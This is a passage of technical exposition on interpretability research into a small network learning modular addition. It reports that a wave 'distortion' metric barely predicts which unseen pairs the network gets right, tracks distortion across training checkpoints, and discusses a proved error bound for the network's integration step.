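Distortion barely predicts which pairs the network gets right. Fuentes and colleagues tested this at epoch 9,400, when the network answered 51% of unseen pairs correctly. For each of the 8,939 unseen pairs, they compared the distortion with the right answer's lead over the other answers. The rank correlations were between −0.026 and −0.006, far from the 0.20 they had set in advance as the smallest meaningful effect.

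The Pizza calculation suggests one reason. In an ideal Pizza network, the distortion is the same for nearly every pair, but the height of the wave varies from zero to its maximum. The lead depends on the height, so distortion could not predict the lead.

They also measured the distortion at 500 checkpoints of the mainline run, one every 100 epochs. The table shows the median across the five key frequencies.

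| Epoch | Median distortion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.49 |
| 1,400 | 0.39 |
| 40,000 | 0.39 |

Most of the drop came during memorisation. At epoch 2,400, the key frequencies still explained only 2.8% of the variation in the logits, compared with 96.9% at epoch 40,000. That share rose mainly between epochs 5,400 and 11,400, while the distortion at individual frequencies rose and fell without a common trend.

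The early drop fits Swaroop's finding that networks arrange their waves well before the waves are strong enough for the network to generalise. Distortion is a ratio, so it can reach its final level while the waves are still tiny. But it can also be low by chance. At frequency 52 it was 0.40 both before training and at the end, so a low value does not show that the circuit has formed. The checkpoints also come from a single run, and the order of events does not show that one change caused the other.

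Yip and colleagues explain how the neurons turn sums of waves into waves in a + b, which none of these measurements does. They describe this step as numerical integration, and their account applies to networks with constant attention. They proved from the weights alone that the relative error of the integration in one network is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. That limit is more than ten times the error they measured.
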